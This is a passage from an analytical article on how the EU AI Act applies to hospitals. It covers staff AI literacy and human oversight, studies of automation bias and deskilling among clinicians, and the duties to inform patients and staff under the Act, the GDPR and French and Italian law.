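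Cabral expects an overseer to have deeper and more specialised knowledge than Article 4 requires of staff in general. The European Commission also says that relying on the instructions for use is not enough for high-risk systems. A receptionist may need to know only that the hospital uses AI on X-rays, while a radiologist needs to know which nodules the program tends to miss. But until Article 26 applies, the AI Act requires only the general training in Article 4 for both.

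### How authorities enforce Article 4

Cabral points out that the Act's fines for breaching Article 26 do not extend to Article 4. Member states may create their own penalties, so the consequences of poor training can differ between countries.

According to the European Commission, national market surveillance authorities were to start enforcing Article 4 in August 2026. The Commission considers a penalty more likely if there is proof that an incident resulted from a lack of training. Hospitals can keep an internal record of what they have taught and to whom. The Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation, and a patient who sued under national law would struggle to prove that better training would have prevented the harm.

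Breaches of Article 26(2) carry the larger fines, but an authority will find them difficult to establish. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address effective oversight. An inspector can count training certificates, but these do not show whether a radiologist would notice a wrong result at the end of a long shift.

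### A training scheme by role

Palmieri, Declerck and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy in healthcare organisations*, propose a scheme called M-SHALF, short for Modular & Stratified Healthcare AI Literacy Framework. All staff take a core module on what AI is, its risks and their legal responsibilities. A hospital that still uses paper records may have to teach basic digital skills first. Staff then follow one of three tracks:

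| Group | Main content | Evidence that they have learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare professionals | Judging AI recommendations, then tools in their own specialty | Simulated cases; records of overridden results |
| Administrative, legal and procurement staff | Regulation, risk assessment, contracts | Procurement checklists; reviews of the provider's documents |
| IT and technical staff | Integration, data quality, bias, updates | Monitoring dashboards; performance audits |

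The scheme's strength is that it includes the people who buy and connect the tools, because a radiologist cannot make up for a hospital contract without access to the logs.

The evidence behind M-SHALF is thin. Palmieri and colleagues found about 20 relevant publications, most of which called for training without specifying skills, and filled the gaps with expert discussions. They describe M-SHALF as a proposal that still needs validation. They wrote it for the old Article 4, though a hospital could use it just as well under the new one. They also expect Article 4 to keep applying to medical devices if these are moved to Section B of Annex I, but Article 2(2) would rule this out.

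*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that no validated instrument measures this kind of literacy. No scheme can therefore yet be shown to produce literate clinicians. The paper also reports that the leading questionnaire on digital health skills records how competent people feel rather than how well they perform. This is a fair argument against a legal duty to guarantee a particular level of literacy. A hospital can still test a narrower skill, for example by giving radiologists X-rays with known diagnoses, including some that the AI program got wrong, and counting how many of those errors they catch.

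### Can clinicians recognise the system's errors?

Oversight protects patients only if clinicians can recognise the system's errors, have the time and authority to act on them, and keep the skill to do so over the years. The evidence is least encouraging on whether clinicians can recognise errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with category suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital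 would tolerate in a real product. Even so, experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

Doctors can still be misled by flawed AI advice after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half of them received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

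The trial was small and used written cases and a general-purpose chatbot. Every participant had received the training, so the trial did not test whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It does show that automation bias can persist after a course longer than many hospitals could give all their doctors. A provider could therefore satisfy the part of Article 14 about remaining "aware" of automation bias without doing much to prevent it.

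Interface design may somewhat reduce the number of abnormalities clinicians miss when AI is wrong. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (Bernstein et al., 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times. They missed 2.7% of certain abnormal cases without AI, but 33% when a supposed AI system wrongly called those X-rays normal. They missed 21% when the system also outlined suspicious areas on the X-rays it flagged. This improvement is worthwhile, but the result is still far worse than without AI, and it is based on only four X-rays that the system wrongly called normal.

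In one study, explaining a model's suggestions did not clearly protect clinicians from its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 American clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Suggestions from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its suggestion, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

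Another common suggestion is that doctors should form their own opinion before they see the AI result. This prevents the AI from influencing their initial judgment, but it can still falsely reassure them afterwards. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which a clinician makes a mistake and the AI agrees with it. Estimates of how often this happens range from 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are.

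Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of nodules and the program misses 10%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 2% of nodules. But faint nodules are hard for both to detect, so the true figure is probably higher. When both miss a nodule, the lack of an alert will seem to confirm that the lungs are clear.

### Do they have the time and authority to act?

If careful checking adds one minute to each X-ray, a hospital with 20,000 X-rays a year needs 333 extra hours, or more than eight working weeks. Hospitals often buy AI to save time, so they may be reluctant to spend it on checking. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also warn that a workplace can penalise doctors for overriding a system, because disagreement takes time and may lead to extra tests. This is an ethical argument, not a measurement, but a hospital can examine whether its own staff ever override the tool and what happens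 when they do.

The best evidence that AI can save time safely comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the control group, and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which can indicate that the screening missed something. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, which met the trial's standard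 for being no worse.

MASAI is stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments because it followed real patients. It shows that a well-designed division of work can succeed even though individual radiologists are prone to automation bias. It does not show that the radiologists caught the AI's errors, since the trial measured their combined result. A hospital also cannot assume the same result with other software or less experienced readers.

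A hospital that copied this arrangement would also depend on the risk score to decide which women's mammograms get a second reader. A radiologist cannot tell from one mammogram whether the score still works, so someone has to track the cancers diagnosed later.

### Do they keep their skill?

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

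Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study was not randomised. The centres performed considerably more colonoscopies in the second period, so haste or tiredness may have contributed, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue or doctors would adjust, so the study justifies precautions but does not prove a lasting effect.

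Doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. This matters under the AI Act because a hospital that suspends a faulty tool needs doctors who still have those skills. Regular sessions without AI would give them practice and let the hospital compare their results over time. Omeljančiuk and colleagues note that trainees who rely on AI from the start may never acquire the skills.

### Who answers for a system that nobody can verify?

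Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the Act leaves clinicians in an unfair position. A doctor must answer for her oversight of a system that the provider designed and the hospital chose, although she cannot independently verify how it works and often the hospital can't either. They want clinicians to have real authority to set aside the system's recommendations.

Article 26(2) places the duty to ensure competent oversight on the hospital. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that the Act does not regulate the clinician directly, and Hogan Lovells likewise holds that the hospital must ensure its overseers are competent. If an authority finds that the hospital gave a radiologist no training or no time, the hospital, not the radiologist, has breached the Act.

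The AI Act does not remove a doctor's liability under national law. A patient can still accuse the doctor of negligence, and a court may ask why the doctor followed or ignored the AI device's output. If the hospital failed to train the doctor, that might help the doctor's defence, though how much would depend on the country.

How unfair this is depends on the tool. A radiologist can check a mark made by the nodule program without knowing how the program works, because she can look at the same X-ray. A doctor who sees a 70% risk of sepsis can't check that number at the bedside. Only the records of earlier patients can show whether about 70 in 100 people with that score went on to develop sepsis. A hospital that assigns the doctor to oversee the tool without giving her those figures has hardly given her the "necessary support".

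## What patients and staff must be told

Doctors who oversee an AI tool need to know how well it performs. For most AI medical devices, the AI Act does not guarantee that patients will be told the hospital uses one, although it is commonly believed to do so.

### Rights that depend on Annex III

Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people that they are "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system", but only if the system falls under Annex III and makes or helps make decisions about people. Most AI medical devices are high-risk only as Annex I systems, so the duty does not apply to them.

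Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act shows the same limit in two other provisions. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. Many hospitals belong to one of these groups. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm the system could cause them, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The hospital sends the results to the market surveillance authority, not to patients. Since the Omnibus, the hospital may refer to its data protection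 assessment instead of repeating the same content.

Annex III largely concerns decisions that people may want to contest, such as those on jobs, credit and public benefits, while Annex I concerns product safety. This may explain the limit, but it is a weak justification in medicine, because a patient whose cancer an AI system missed has as much reason as a rejected loan applicant to ask what part the system played.

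### Where hospital guidance goes further

In their compliance guide, Dennstädt and colleagues list informing patients as mandatory, require explanations on request and call for a fundamental rights assessment for "every high-risk AI deployment". They apply these requirements to a hypothetical program that sorts breast cancer patients into risk categories and suggests treatments to their doctors. Such a program is a medical device, but its use does not appear to be listed in Annex III, so the duties in Articles 26(11), 27 and 86 would not apply to it.

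The guide bases the right to an explanation on Article 26, which contains no such right. It cites Articles 50 and 52 on informing patients, but Article 52 deals with general-purpose AI models. Article 52 was the transparency article in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so the number may come from an old draft.

The commentary *The AI Act* interprets Article 50 as a duty to inform users, who are mostly clinicians. This interpretation is more plausible for a diagnostic tool, since radiologists, not patients, use it. But the relevant paragraph, Article 50(1), binds the provider, not the hospital.

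*Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*, a February 2026 draft guide from France's national health authority (HAS) and data protection authority (CNIL), follows the Act more closely. It lists the fundamental rights assessment only "le cas échéant" (where applicable) and mentions the right to an explanation only for "certain" systems.

A hospital can reasonably follow the stricter advice as good practice. But a patient who complains to the authorities under Article 85 that nobody told him about a nodule program cannot rely on Article 26(11).

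### Three tools in one hospital

The program that marks lung nodules on chest X-rays is only an Annex I system, so the AI Act does not require the hospital to mention it to patients. Article 50(1) does not require disclosure to patients either, because they never interact with the program.

Suppose the emergency department buys a class IIa program that takes each patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure and suggests one of five levels of urgency to the nurse. The program falls under both Annex I and Annex III. The exception for narrow tasks does not apply because the program uses personal data to evaluate each patient's health, which counts as profiling. The hospital therefore has the duties in Articles 26(11), 27 and 86 as well as the ordinary duties in Article 26. Nothing in the wording of these articles exempts medical devices.

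The earlier start date, 2 December 2027, seems to apply to this program. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 26 and 27, so the legislators may not have postponed it when they postponed those articles. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a patient probably could not rely on it before the high-risk rules apply.

Article 26(11) does not specify what form the notice must take or when it must be given. A recital adds that the notice should state the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation. A sign at the reception desk and a line on the triage form would probably be enough, and staff could inform an unconscious patient later.

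Suppose a man with chest pain is rated low urgency, waits five hours and turns out to have had a heart attack. Under Article 86 he can ask the hospital what part the program played. The hospital would have to tell him what urgency level the program suggested, whether the nurse made her own assessment, and the main reasons for the decision, but it would not have to show him the source code.

The third tool is a chatbot on the hospital's website that answers questions about appointments. Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time the conversation starts, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission published guidelines on it in July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*). The guidelines give examples of exceptions but are not specific to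 health care (RAPS, *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*).

A hospital that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name is the provider and must itself include the notice. If the chatbot also asks about symptoms and tells people how urgently they need emergency care, it is probably both a medical device and an Annex III system.

| | Nodule program | Emergency triage program | Appointments chatbot |
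|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital must tell patients, Article 26(11) | No | Yes | No |
| Right to an explanation, Article 86 | No | Yes, for significant decisions | No |
| Fundamental rights assessment, Article 27 | No | Yes, if the hospital is public or provides a public service | No |
| Notice that it is AI, Article 50(1) | No duty towards patients | Only if patients interact with it | Yes, from the provider |
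| Start date | None of these duties applies | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 50 places a few duties on deployers. A hospital that uses AI to infer patients' emotions from their faces or voices must tell them it is doing so. It must also label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An AI-drafted letter to one patient is not published, so the labelling rule does not cover it.

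### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to patients' data regardless of the software's risk class. Li's *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots* describes the GDPR and the AI Act as parallel regimes that do not make each other redundant.

Articles 13 and 14 GDPR require the hospital to tell patients why it processes their data, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. If the nodule program runs on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer is normally one of the recipients. But unless the software is used to make automated decisions covered by Article 22, no provision expressly requires the hospital to say that the software uses AI, so a patient could read an accurate privacy notice and not learn that a program had examined her X-ray.

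The hospital must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 GDPR if the processing is likely to create a high risk, as large-scale use of health data normally does. HAS and CNIL list this assessment among the deployer's duties without the qualification they attach to Article 27. For a high-risk system, Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the hospital to use the provider's information to prepare the assessment. The GDPR does not require the hospital to publish it.

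Article 22 GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Having a person sign off on every result may not be enough for a hospital to avoid this rule, given the Court of Justice's judgment in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say that it had made no decision, while the bank could not explain the score.

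The emergency triage program raises a similar problem if nurses confirm nearly every suggestion without assessing the patient themselves. Unlike in the credit case, the hospital both runs the program and makes the decision, so the patient at least knows whom to ask. But the Court's broad view of what counts as a decision does not seem limited to credit, and a five-hour wait can affect a person more than a refused loan.

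If Article 22 applies, the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows such decisions for reasons of substantial public interest, because the program uses health data. An emergency department could rarely obtain valid consent, so the safer course is for the nurse to actually assess the patient. Patients also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court held in 2025 that people must be able to understand how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula is not enough.

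The nodule program is less of a problem, since a radiologist reads every X-ray. Breast screening like that tested in the MASAI trial, where the AI's score decided which mammograms got a second reader, is harder to classify. A radiologist still read every image, so a court might not consider the loss of a second reader significant enough, but a woman whose cancer was missed could argue that it was.

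### France and Italy

The AI Act leaves room for national disclosure rules. Article 50(6), for example, preserves other transparency duties that member states impose on deployers.

In France, Article L.4001-3 of the public health code covers medical devices whose algorithms were trained on massive data. A health professional who decides to use one for prevention, diagnosis or treatment must ensure that the patient has been told about its use and, where applicable, about the resulting interpretation. A radiologist in a French hospital must therefore make sure that patients know about the nodule program, even though the AI Act does not require it.

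The French rule, Article L.4001-3, covers only medical devices, so it does not apply to a transcription program with no medical purpose. Patients may think it covers more. In its leaflet, HAS (2026) tells them that professionals must inform them whenever they use AI in their care. AP-HP's *Intelligence artificielle en santé*, from the legal department of the Paris public hospitals, also refers to specialised AI in general.

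It also requires that people be informed, but not that they consent. Other rules may require agreement for a particular use. For example, a doctor needs the patient's agreement before recording their voice, according to Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*. Her article covers the final version of the HAS and CNIL guide, which the two bodies adopted on 18 November 2026. The guide clarifies existing rules and creates no new duties, according to Frapin (2026), in *IA en santé*.

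Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, gives patients the right to be informed about the use of AI technologies in their care, whether or not the software is a medical device. It also leaves the medical decision to the doctor. It does not specify who must inform the patient, when, or in how much detail. Article 13 requires members of the intellectual professions to tell clients, in clear, simple and exhaustive language, about the AI systems they use. This probably covers doctors in private practice.

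Where no such law exists, a patient may have to rely on the general rules of informed consent. Solaiman and Malik find it unclear whether doctors in the EU can be liable for not telling a patient that they considered an AI recommendation. Analyses of American case law suggest that doctors in the US generally would not be liable.

### Telling staff

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Unlike Article 26(11), this duty also covers high-risk systems outside Annex III, so it can apply to AI medical devices.

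The Act is less clear about which workers count as affected. Employers must tell them that they "will be subject to the use" of the system. A narrow reading covers only people whom the system assesses or directs. The nodule program assesses X-rays, so the patient would be subject to it, while the radiologist would only be using it. On a broader reading, the radiologist is affected too because the program changes how she works. A recital gives the broader reading some support because it refers to informing workers about the planned deployment of high-risk systems at the workplace, without limiting this to systems that evaluate them.

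The narrow reading becomes hard to defend if the software records how long each radiologist looks at an image and how often she rejects its marks. The hospital may need some of these data for oversight, but a manager could also use them to rank radiologists by speed or by how often they disagree with the software. The radiologists are then subject to the system in much the same way as warehouse workers whose scanners measure their pace.

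If the provider intends the program to monitor or evaluate workers' performance, it is also an Annex III system. The hospital must then also inform the radiologists under Article 26(11) if the program helps it make decisions about them. A hospital that uses an ordinary diagnostic tool to monitor or evaluate its radiologists departs from the tool's instructions and probably breaches Article 26(1).

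National law may require more than informing staff, and Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep rules that protect workers better. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The GDPR also gives clinicians the same information rights over their own data as patients. A hospital would be wise to tell staff about every high-risk device and explain who can see the records and whether managers may use them in appraisals, because radiologists may stop overriding a device if they fear that overrides will count against them.

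### Should hospitals tell every patient?

Many patients want to be told when AI is used in their care. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), Platt and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 American adults. Of these, 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified, and only about 5% said it was not true at all. Answering a survey takes little effort, so these results do not show how many would read a notice. *Plaidoyer IA dans les soins* (2024), by France Assos Santé, the French federation of patients' associations, reports patients' questions, including whether they must consent, what happens if they refuse, and whether the radiologist or the AI signs the report.

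However, disclosure can reduce trust. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Participants rated the doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic when the advertisement mentioned that they used AI, even if only for administrative work. The differences were small, and people may react differently to a doctor they already know.

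In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier and colleagues also found that disclosure had a small effect. They asked more than 1,400 members of a patient panel at an American health system to rate replies to medical questions. Respondents preferred the replies drafted by AI, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written them.

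Staying silent about AI use also carries a risk. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. The experiments mostly concerned settings outside medicine, but a patient who learns about the nodule program only after a missed cancer may well react the same way.

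Two arguments against telling every patient about AI are stronger than the loss of trust. Hospitals use AI in so many places that patients may stop reading the notices. Explaining it in person also takes radiologists time, and patients might benefit more if they spent that time checking the images. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health leaders in the United States were still debating the question in September 2026.

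These arguments are reasons to avoid long explanations, but they don't rule out a short notice. A hospital can add two sentences to the appointment letter, saying that software helps to read X-rays and that a radiologist makes the diagnosis, with a link to a list of its AI tools. It can reserve conversations for cases in which AI changes the patient's care, for example when its output determines whether a second radiologist reads a mammogram. HAS and CNIL recommend training staff to explain a system's limits and uncertainties to patients and to tell them that doctors may depart from its results.

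The hospital should also decide in advance what happens if a patient objects to the use of AI. A radiologist can usually read a chest X-ray without nodule-detection software. In a screening service built around AI, however, the hospital may have to find a second reader, and it should tell patients before they choose that refusing AI could delay their results.
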